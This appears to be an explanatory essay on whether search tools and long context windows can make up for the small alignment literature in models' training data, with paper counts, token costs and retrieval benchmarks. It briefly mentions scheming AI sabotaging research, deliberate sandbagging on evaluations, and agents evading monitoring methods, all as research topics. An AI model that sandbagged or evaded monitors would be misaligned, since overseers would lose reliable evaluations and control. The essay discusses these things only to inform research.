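# Can retrieval and long context make up for a small alignment literature in training data?

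## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Its literature of papers, forum posts, reports and books is small compared with that of mainstream machine learning. This may matter because AI companies and many independent researchers hope to hand much of alignment research over to AI systems. The language models in those systems get most of their knowledge from text, so a model trained on little writing about alignment may be worse at alignment research than at ordinary machine-learning research.

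Developers could respond by training a model further on the alignment literature. Or they could leave the model as it is and supply the literature while it works, through a search tool or by pasting documents into its prompt. The second option looks attractive because such a small literature should be easy to supply. How far it can work depends on how knowledge stored in a model's weights differs from knowledge supplied in its prompt.

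### How facts get into the weights

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than an English word on average, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the main stage of building a model, a training program runs through up to trillions of tokens. It compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers used to compute its output, to make the right token slightly more probable. The model learns facts this way, without anyone entering them by hand, because storing "Paris" helps it predict the end of "the capital of France is". A model's parametric knowledge is what it can use from its weights alone, without any information supplied in the prompt.

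In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer, and tested them on phrasings that had not appeared in training for that person. The models quickly learned general statistics, such as which universities are common. Performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser with no information about any individual. The models began to match the right birthplace to the right name only after this plateau, which lasted longer when each person was rarer in the data. Its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network was forming the attention circuits, which move information between positions in the text and later retrieve a fact when a name appears. The facts themselves are stored mostly in the feed-forward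 layers, which work roughly like a lookup table.

To measure how often a fact must appear in pretraining before a model learns it, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as one about a spice called Arqous that is extracted from celery stalks. They mixed differently worded statements of these facts into the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on four-choice questions in English rose from 34%, not far above chance, with no exposures to a peak of 96%. Most of the gain came in the first 300 or so exposures, and accuracy levelled off near 1,000. Repetition also has to continue, because earlier experiments that *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises found that a model learns a fact through many tiny updates, each of which decays unless the fact appears again.

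These counts come from models far smaller than any a laboratory would use for research, and they shouldn't be read as a threshold for large ones. *LMEnt* (2025) found that even in small models, frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets, and suggested that when a fact appears in training may matter too. Still, the results suggest counting mentions per fact rather than tokens per field. A famous alignment term has probably appeared in pretraining text many thousands of times, but research also depends on many results that have appeared far less often, such as a negative result that one person reported in one forum post.

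### How text in the prompt reaches the answer

In-context knowledge is what a model can use because the text is in its prompt. The model processes the prompt and the question together, and attention at each position can draw on earlier tokens. If a document in the prompt gives a date, attention can carry that date forward to where the model uses it in the answer. This doesn't change the weights, so the model retains nothing of the text once it leaves the prompt. In-context knowledge is appealing for a small literature because it doesn't require repetition, and one clear statement can be enough.

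Supplying information in the prompt can also fail, because a model may still answer from what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. On average the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often. All 31 models became more likely to answer from the prompt when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the false claim replaced the bare sentence. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who plans to supply whole papers, but the wording of the question alone could change the result by tens of percentage points within a single model.

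The same experiments also give evidence on how much rarity matters. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the memorised answer clearly more often for countries with common names than for countries with rare ones, as one would expect if frequent facts are stored more firmly. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two fairly large models from a family reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, did not show this pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models with that much training may store even rare items firmly, in which case the frequency effect is a symptom of undertraining. Alternatively, their estimate of how often each name occurs, which comes from general word counts, may not match Qwen3's training text. If the first explanation holds for technical material as well as for capitals, the shortage of alignment literature in training data is less of a problem than it looks. That is a large extrapolation, though,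 because capitals are among the best-documented facts.

A model may have little stored knowledge of an obscure alignment result that could conflict with the document. Problems are more likely when alignment researchers use an everyday word such as "debate" or "control" in a special sense, and the weights mostly encode the ordinary sense. Extra text in the prompt can also do harm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on six models in which an irrelevant passage before a question made the models abandon answers from their stored knowledge in over 60% of cases.

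A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, which limits how much text a prompt can hold. If the entire alignment literature fit, one could in principle paste all of it in. If it doesn't fit, a program can select parts of it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches a document store for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes the traditional version of RAG as retrieving once and generating once, which means there is no second search to correct a first one that misses relevant passages.

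In agentic search, the model decides what to search for and when to stop. As *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the process, the model writes out its reasoning about what information is still missing and issues a query, and the retriever adds the passages it finds to the context. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another query. Each query can use terms found in the previous round, which helps a model that starts without the field's vocabulary.

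### Why the size of the literature is thought to matter

Several writers on automating alignment research name data as a condition for it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith lists creating "the necessary data" alongside time, compute and staff. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* goes further and treats today's human research, even when it looks impractical, as the data for later work that AI systems will assist or drive.

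The most explicit attempt to quantify the shortage of alignment data is a forum post, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, which is about the order in which AI will make different areas of research ten times faster. The post scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able or cheaper to run) from 1 to 10 on seven factors. Higher scores mean that AI should speed up the area more easily. On data availability, the safety areas score from 2.00 for AI control (getting safe work out of models one does not trust) to 4.88 for interpretability (studying what goes on inside a network), while the capabilities areas score from 5.88 to 7.75.

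The gap in data is wide, but the author gives this factor a weight of only 0.2, the lowest of the seven. Feedback quality, meaning how easily one can tell whether a piece of work succeeded, has a weight of 2.5. The table shows the average of the published scores for each group and how much each factor adds to the final difference. A plus sign means the factor favours capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the gap |
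|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Data availability | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
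| Weighted total | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Taken at face value, this means that completely fixing the data shortage would close 0.08 of a gap of 1.24. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the weight given to data availability. If the weight were raised from 0.2 to 2.5, the same as feedback quality, data availability would account for nearly half of a larger gap.

The scores are also uncertain. The author skimmed a sample of papers and read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, then rated each area and averaged those ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, weighting the human rating against the AI ratings five to three. The human rating for data availability drew on the number of papers Google Scholar returned for relevant keywords, which probably undercounts a field where much of the discussion happens on forums. The project took about a week. The author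 says the conclusions are sensitive to the weights, is "quite uncertain" about both the weights and the scores, and asks readers to take the results lightly. One commenter objected that measuring capability gains will become slow and expensive as AI systems take on tasks that last weeks or months, while many areas of alignment can still learn from short tasks.

Others also expect capabilities research to advance faster than alignment research, but rely little on data to explain why. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, bases this expectation on the clear metrics in capabilities research and the open conceptual questions in alignment. The size of the literature is therefore one of several possible reasons alignment research might lag, and a minor one according to the only numerical estimate.

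The small alignment literature is, however, a suspected cause that people can address. The forecast's author recommends that safety researchers release internal notes and failed experiments and record how they work, including their brainstorming sessions. AI systems could then be trained on that material or given it as "additional context".

### A chain of five links

For additional context to make up for a small literature, a search must find the right texts, and those texts must fit in the model's context window. The model must then read them accurately and understand them, and that understanding must lead to better research.

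Suppose an AI agent is designing a test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. An old forum post in its document store describes trying the obvious design and explains why it fails, and the agent could easily follow the argument. But the post calls the behaviour "strategic failure" and never uses the word "sandbagging", which is in every one of the agent's queries, so the search tool ranks the post below two hundred others. The agent proposes the design that failed, even though four of the links were sound. The proposal also cites a dozen related papers, which makes it look better informed than it is.

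Small losses also compound. If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold 59% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real links aren't independent and an agent that searches again can recover from a poor first search. Still, an excellent score on one link, such as finding a sentence in a very long prompt, is weak evidence that research improves.

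### Facts, concepts and judgement

How much has to go right also depends on what the agent is missing. It might lack a fact, such as that a certain monitoring method failed on a certain model. It might lack a concept or skill, such as understanding "deceptive alignment" well enough to build an experiment around it. Or it might lack research judgement, the sense of which questions are worth a year's work and which results to distrust.

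There is evidence that models learn facts and skills from training text in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger), but the answers to the mathematical ones almost never did. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, and the same document often helped with many questions of the same type. The mathematics was elementary, and it is a guess that the pattern extends to research skills.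 If it does, a model that lacks a fact needs one right document, which search tools are good at finding, while a model that lacks a skill may need many worked examples that don't obviously match the query.

The form of the retrieved text may also matter. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieving ordinary documents often gave reasoning models little help on hard mathematics, science and coding problems, and sometimes hurt. Retrieving short descriptions of how to tackle a similar sub-problem, from a store of 32 million, did help. When the models were allowed more attempts, accuracy rose 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over a method that used the same computation without retrieval. Most alignment papers look more like the ordinary documents than like these short descriptions.

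Judgement is even harder to define. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) includes the amount of training data among five properties that decide how fast AI takes over a research task, but it argues that the main bottleneck in alignment is turning a vague worry into a precise question and choosing which directions matter. Africa argues that AI can propose twenty ways to formalise a concern, but a person still has to see which one captures it. Africa guesses at a roughly twofold gain from this kind of exchange and no step change within 18 months of March 2026, but admits that the quantitative evidence is thin. Published papers are an awkward source for this kind of knowledge because they report the question that researchers settled on and seldom the ones they rejected.

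## How much alignment writing exists and what fits in a context window

Current frontier models accept prompts of about one million tokens, which is enough for roughly 66 research papers. Published counts of the alignment literature range from about 2,300 papers to about 45,000 articles, so even by the lowest count the whole literature is far too big for one prompt. Parts of it do fit, and reading all of it in batches costs less than one might expect. The share that fits and the cost of reading everything depend on how broadly the field is defined, and the people who counted defined it very differently.

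### Four counts of the literature

The oldest count, and the only one in tokens, comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which collected 89.2 million tokens (53.6 million words) of papers, forum posts, blogs, books, wikis and transcripts of talks. This total overstates the size of the alignment literature at the time, because about three-quarters of the roughly 41,600 documents were included only for comparison: 28,252 posts from LessWrong, a general forum on reasoning and AI, 1,679 papers on neighbouring AI topics, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

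The much smaller core of the collection consisted of 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research, and 707 papers that Kirchner and colleagues gathered from bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches. They then trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other AI papers that alignment papers cite, and it added 4,621 more papers. The classifier was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The collection also stops in June 2022, when the field was growing fast, having gone from under 20 articles a year to over 400 in about five years.

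The collection survives as StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which volunteers maintain. It now takes selected posts from LessWrong instead of all of them, and StampyAI warns that those posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. Someone who works on the dataset said in 2026 that the public copy was out of date and that the software did not yet collect comments. The missing comments matter for research because they often contain the objections to a post.

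In 2026 a newcomer to the field built a database of AI safety papers written since 2020. The newcomer started with about 350 papers, some found by Anthropic's model Claude and some taken from existing lists, then gathered every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database has since grown to close to 4,000 papers. This method misses blog posts and anything else outside the citation network, and it favours work related to the first 350 papers. When a reader suggested further sources, the newcomer found that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research, and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, an interpretability site. The newcomer also expects coverage of 2020 and 2021 to be thin.

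A third count covers the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that they accepted from 2019 to 2026 and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The safety share rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, although the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. More than two-fifths of the safety papers therefore date from 2026, and some will have come out too late for current models to have trained on them. OpenAI, for example, gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra.

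The conference count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its compilers describe as a large part of safety work. As a result, it includes few papers on some topics, with 9 on AI control and 5 on model organisms, which are models researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it.

The largest count, about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, comes from *Still a drop in the bucket* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO uses what it calls a "very broad definition", which includes many ideas commonly linked to AI safety and security. A machine-learning model identifies the articles, and ETO warns that it produces false positives and that the totals are estimates. The totals cover only articles with English titles and abstracts. Newer ETO tables, for 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with American authors,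 or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether.

The ETO count is nearly twenty times the conference count, and differences in years or sources can't explain much of that gap. ETO's 45,000 safety articles are almost as many as all the papers, on any subject, that the three conferences accepted in eight years. Most of the ETO articles are probably not what an alignment researcher would call alignment research.

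### From papers to tokens

Comparing these counts with a context window requires a typical paper length, and 15,000 tokens is a reasonable assumption. In Kirchner and colleagues' collection, a token was about 0.6 of a word, so 15,000 tokens would be about 9,000 words. The ratio varies because models split text differently. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* put a million tokens at about 555,000 words for one Claude model and 750,000 for another, which makes 15,000 tokens between about 8,300 and 11,250 words. Alderson, in *why claudes new 1m context length is a big deal*, uses a rule of thumb of 500 to 1,000 tokens a page. At that rate the paper would be 15 to 30 pages long, which is plausible for a machine-learning paper with its references and an appendix.

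Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a far higher figure, about 125,000 tokens for a research paper that is a 500-kilobyte PDF. It uses the same ratio of four bytes per token for a 10-kilobyte web page (2,500 tokens), so the PDF estimate seems to count the whole file as text, including fonts and figures. If the estimate were right, a window would hold eight papers instead of 66. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* set a separate limit of 600 images or PDF pages per request, which is only 30 papers at 20 pages each. That limit is another reason to extract the text before sending papers to a model.

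Kirchner and colleagues' collection also suggests that 15,000 tokens per paper may be too high. It lists about 8,000 papers, which at that length would total 120 million tokens, but the whole collection contains only 89 million. Either the papers were shorter or some contributed only a title and an abstract.

The table below uses 15,000 tokens for each paper and 2,100 for each forum post in the 2022 core, which is the average document length in that collection. It uses Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens.

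| Body of text | Documents | Tokens | Windows of one million tokens | Cost of reading it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the 2022 collection | 2,845 | 15 million | 15 | $60 |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 35 million | 35 | $140 |
| The 2026 database | 4,000 | 60 million | 60 | $240 |
| Whole 2022 collection, with baselines | 41,600 | 89 million | 89 | $357 |
| ETO's broad count, 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 675 million | 675 | $2,700 |
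| All papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 837 million | 837 | $3,348 |

Even the narrowest body of text in the table is fifteen times too big for a context window. The literature seems easy to supply because it is small compared with machine learning research. ETO's safety articles are about 2% of AI research, which implies that AI research as a whole runs to more than two million articles and over 30 billion tokens.

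Most of these counts leave out forum posts, mainly because they are hard to collect systematically rather than to save space. Including them would not add much. If the Alignment Forum has doubled since 2022 and its posts average 5,000 tokens, more than twice the figure above, they would total about 21 million tokens, a third of the size of the 2026 database.

### Window sizes and prices

Anthropic's current *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for all four of the company's latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but that includes the model's output, and the longest prompt it accepts is 922,000 tokens. The table gives the prices that apply when the window is full, as of late 2026.

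| Model | Longest prompt (tokens) | Input price per million tokens | Cost of reading 4,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $480 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $4 | $240 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $2 | $120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 922,000 | $20 | $1,200 |

For two of these models, filling the context window costs more per token. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for Astra but doubles the rate for prompts over 272,000 tokens. Reading the 4,000 papers about 18 at a time would reduce the bill to $600 but would take about 220 requests. Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so it could read all 4,000 papers, six at a time, for $6. Google has a similar surcharge, and in August 2026 it charged $2 per million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $4 for prompts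 over 200,000 tokens. Google's *Gemini models* gave the input limit of the preceding version, Gemini 3 Pro, as 1,048,576 tokens.

A single reading is cheap, but the model processes the prompt again each time an agent takes a step, such as running a command or a search. An agent that takes 200 steps with a full window of papers would cost $800 in input on Opus 5.5 at the standard rate. Developers can avoid most of this cost through prompt caching, in which the provider stores the processed prompt and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic charges double the standard rate to store a prompt for an hour and, on Opus 5.5, one-twentieth of the standard rate for each reuse. The same 200 steps would then cost about $48 if they all fell within the hour, not counting the text the agent adds as it works.

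Two young companies offer larger windows. In July 2026, Refiant launched a group of models called Protea with a window of 10 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a model with a window of 4 million tokens. At 15,000 tokens a paper, Protea would hold 666 papers and Savant 266, so the 2026 database would fill six Protea windows or fifteen Savant windows.

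Long windows take a lot of computation because standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work. Savant's attention selects a limited set of positions for each token, and Subquadratic reports that at 4 million tokens this takes 575 times less computation per attention layer. The company says Savant's general ability approaches that of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, so for now a researcher who wants the longer window may have to accept a weaker model. These are the companies' own claims, and the size of a window doesn't show how well a model uses what is in it.

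Context windows have grown very quickly. Alderson recalls that GPT-3.5's context window held 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of one paper. But the literature is growing too. The 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026 total about 15 million tokens, enough to fill fifteen one-million-token windows.

### Selecting, compressing and reading in turns

When a text collection is too big for the context window, a developer can choose part of it, shorten all of it, or have the model read it piece by piece, and each approach loses different information.

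With selection, a person or a search tool picks out perhaps 60 papers relevant to the question, and the model reads them in full, including their methods, caveats and appendices. Few research questions need more papers than that. However, the model may not be able to tell from those papers that the search missed something important.

Compression keeps every document but shortens it. In the 2026 database, for example, the author tried to fit as much information as possible about each paper into an entry short enough that an AI system with a particular problem could read every entry and decide which papers to read in full. Claude summarized and tagged each paper and recorded details such as its authors and year. Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the work and Opus 4.6 did the rest. At the prices of the time, $3 per million tokens for Sonnet and $5 for Opus, reading 4,000 papers in that proportion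 would have a one-time cost of about $216.

At 250 tokens each, summaries of 4,000 papers would fill a one-million-token window. Each summary would be 140 to 190 words, about the length of an abstract and a sixtieth the length of the full paper. The summaries would have to be shorter than that to leave room for the question and the answer. At 200 tokens each they would take up 800,000 tokens, and the remaining 200,000 could hold a dozen full papers that the model chose after looking through the summaries.

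This kind of compression could help with differences in vocabulary. If a model tags every paper from one fixed list, papers on "strategic failure" and "sandbagging" can end up under the same tag. But the tags have to be specific enough, and one reader complained that the database's category for adversarial robustness combined several quite different kinds of attack. A more serious problem is that Claude writes the summary before anyone has asked the question. A 150-word summary will rarely include a negative result from an appendix, and a model that sees only the summary has no reason to open the paper.

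The database's author reports that it has been useful, especially for finding datasets released with little-known papers. Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and required computing power, but the author advises against putting much trust in those scores.

The remaining approach is to have a program divide the 4,000 papers into 60 batches and give the model one batch at a time, along with the question. The model takes notes on each batch, and a final prompt contains all the notes. If the notes ran to 5,000 tokens a batch, they would total 300,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context window. This would cost about $250 per question on Opus 5.5, including the notes, or about $125 at the half price Anthropic charges for work that can wait.

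Unlike a summary written in advance, these notes can be tailored to the question. But reading in batches makes papers harder to compare. Any two papers have only about a one in sixty chance of landing in the same batch, so the model will usually read them separately and can connect them only if it happened to note the relevant point from both. It could easily miss a contradiction between two results when neither looks remarkable on its own. Subquadratic argues more broadly that all such workarounds are slow or discard information before it is clear whether the model needs it. The company sells a long-context model, but its criticism is fair when applied to summaries and one-off selection.

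### Which definitions of the literature fit

By ETO's definition, the alignment literature is too big for a single prompt even when summarized. At 250 tokens each, 45,000 summaries total over 11 million tokens, more than Protea's window. By the definition used for the 2026 database, the full texts are sixty times too big, but the summaries fit.

Dropping weak papers would not shrink the literature enough to fit in one context window. The 2026 database's author thinks that most of its papers are not substantive and that academics wrote many of them to build a reputation rather than to make AI less dangerous. The author had been in the field for only about a month, and this judgment may be too harsh. But even if nine papers in ten were worthless, the other 400 would fill six windows. Fitting the database into one window would mean discarding more than 98% of it. The result might be very useful,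 but it would be a course reading list rather than the literature.

A single topic is more likely to fit in a context window. The 2,328 papers in the conference count fall into 17 topics, and 11 of these are small enough for one window. For example, the 34 papers on scheming and deception take up about 510,000 tokens, which leaves almost half the window for forum posts and the agent's own work. The other six topics, which contain 89% of the papers, are too big. Alignment training has 457 papers, which would fill seven windows, and interpretability has 657, which would fill ten.

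Some of the topics look small only because the conferences publish little of the work on them. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them, has 27 conference papers, or about 405,000 tokens. But Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment research tends to appear on the Alignment Forum, and their category closest to agent foundations, "alignment foundations", already had 988 articles in 2022. Even at 2,100 tokens each, those would fill two windows.

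## Finding the right documents with search and retrieval

The alignment literature doesn't fit in one prompt, so something has to choose which documents the model reads. Search tools do this well when one document contains the answer and uses the same words as the question. They do much worse when a researcher starts from an open problem and needs all the relevant work, which is more common in alignment research.

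### From a question to a set of passages

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers, using all the usual retrieval steps. The system first splits each paper into passages of 250 words and puts the paper's title in front of each one. Without the title, a reader couldn't tell what "this" refers to in a passage that begins "this did not work on larger models". A paper of 9,000 words makes 36 passages, so the 2026 database of 4,000 safety papers would make about 144,000. Splitting can put a result and the caveat that limits it in different passages, so the search may return only the result.

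The search tool then scores passages against the query. The oldest method still in wide use counts shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up one term for each word *t* in the query *q*:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in document *d*, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are settings. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words that few documents contain. Each further occurrence of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and matches in longer documents count for less. This length penalty can badly hurt results when a tool indexes whole documents instead of passages. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document raised BM25's recall by 64% and nearly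 doubled the accuracy of the agent using it.

A query word that doesn't occur in a document adds nothing to the document's score. This is why the post on "strategic failure" ranked low for queries about "sandbagging" in the earlier example.

Embedding search is the usual way around this. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 numbers, and its training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar vectors. The tool computes the vectors of all passages in advance, computes one for the query, and ranks the passages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

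cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Sandbagging" and "strategic failure" will be close only if the embedding model has learned that they are related. Asai and colleagues, who trained their own embedding model further on scientific papers, note that off-the-shelf models often perform poorly in fields they weren't built for. So a shortage of alignment text in training data could weaken the search tool as well as the model that uses it.

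Embedding search is fast because the model processes queries and passages separately, but this also makes it miss how a particular query relates to a particular passage. A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and one passage together, can correct some of these mistakes. OpenScholar takes the 100 passages closest to the query, adds results from two outside search services, and reranks everything. It keeps at most three passages per paper and gives extra weight to papers with many citations, so an obscure forum post would rank lower. It then puts the top passages into the prompt of a language model, which drafts an answer, criticises the draft, and can search again for whatever the draft lacks.

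### Measuring what a search misses

The basic measure of a search tool is recall at k, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = (relevant documents in the first k results) / (all relevant documents)

Recall@k is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top k search results, and the right k depends on how much the model can read afterwards. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific agents, uses recall@30 for finding one target paper, while *ScholarQuest* (2026), which tests broader paper searches, uses recall@25 and recall@100.

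Average recall can overstate how often a search finds everything an answer needs. Suppose an answer needs two papers, one that proposes a way of monitoring AI agents and one that reports how agents evade it. If the search finds each paper 80% of the time, average recall is 80%. But if the two searches are independent, the model gets both papers only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and with four papers the figure falls to 41%. Real searches aren't fully independent, so the chance of finding both papers could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. A model that finds only the first paper may recommend a monitoring method that agents are known to evade.

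Recall also ignores the order of the results. nDCG@10, a common measure, accounts for order by giving a relevant document at position i of the first ten 1/log₂(i + 1) points. First place is worth 1 point and tenth place 0.29. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1, which many papers multiply by 100.

### What embeddings cannot rank

A vector of fixed size can't represent every possible notion of relevance. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved this for a collection of n documents in which any set of k might be the right answer to some query. They assume vectors of length 1 and require each relevant document to beat each irrelevant one by a similarity of at least 2γ, a margin that protects the ranking against noise. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

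d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is short. Two queries with different answer sets must disagree about the order of at least one pair of documents, and the required margin forces their vectors at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector without any two overlapping. All these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Since each answer set needs its own query, C(n, k) can't exceed that number.

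A small literature is far below this limit. With γ at 0.1, vectors need at least 42 dimensions to return every possible set of 10 passages from a collection of 100,000, and at least 329 to return every possible set of 100. Weller and colleagues tested models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. They also optimised vectors directly for the task, without producing them from text, and extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions could return every possible pair from about 4 million documents.

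Real embedding models fail much sooner. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and asked 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with two correct answers. The embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall even in their first 100 results. With only 46 descriptions, the best model put fewer than 60% of the right answers in the top two, although 12-dimensional embeddings are enough in principle. Training a model on similar questions barely helped. BM25 came close to a perfect score because the questions and descriptions used the same words.

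The test is deliberately hard, since almost every pair of the 46 descriptions is the answer to some question. In a real literature, most pairs of papers would never be relevant to the same question. But researchers do ask for odd combinations, such as all papers on any topic that report a negative result on a model with more than 30 billion parameters. If a collection is small enough for a language model to read, the model can do the ranking itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly.

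### When the question and the document share no words

BM25's near-perfect score depended on exact word matches. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the leading embedding models.

Matching a research question to a useful document often takes more than recognizing synonyms. *BRIGHT* (2024) tests this with 1,384 queries from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding, where it takes reasoning to see why a document is relevant. A question about a bug may need a page on the underlying program logic, and a mathematics problem may need another problem that uses the same theorem. The best search model originally scored 24.3 out of 100 on nDCG@10. Adding a language model's reasoning about the query to the search helped, but every system stayed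 below 30. Search models trained for such queries have since improved. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports nDCG@10 scores of 33.8 for the best one tested and 14.5 for BM25 on the part of the benchmark that comes from question-and-answer sites.

Alignment documents are also hard to search because forum writers and academics often use different names for related ideas. A forum post may discuss "wireheading" where a paper has "reward tampering". Work on "eliciting latent knowledge" overlaps with papers on detecting lies from a model's internal activations, which may never use the phrase. A search over StampyAI's dataset, which mixes papers with forum posts, constantly has to match terms across these vocabularies. None of the benchmarks above measures how often searches fail to do this for alignment. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*,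 Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a similar problem in research on rare knowledge, where machine-learning, ethics and language-processing researchers use different terms and tests, which makes their findings hard to compare.

### How well literature-search systems work

PaperQA2, an early agent for searching the scientific literature, did about as well as human experts at finding specific facts buried in papers. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions, mostly about obscure findings in recent biology papers, in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). Each answer had to be in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. PaperQA2 searches by keyword, splits the papers it finds into pieces and ranks the pieces by embedding. A language model then summarises what each of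 the top 30 pieces says about the question and scores its relevance, and the best summaries go into the final prompt.

PaperQA2 got 66.0% of all questions right, and 85.2% of those it chose to answer. People with or studying for doctorates in biology or a related science scored 67.7% and 73.8% on the same two measures, with about a week, full internet access and a cash incentive. The summarising step helped a great deal, but only with a capable model. When Skarlinski and colleagues used weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for this step, accuracy was lower than with no summaries.

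Every retrieval system in the comparison except one commercial tool, Elicit, beat frontier models that had no retrieval. The questions favoured retrieval, because Skarlinski and colleagues chose findings that a model was unlikely to have learned. But an alignment researcher looking for a negative result in a single forum post is also looking for something a model probably hasn't learned.

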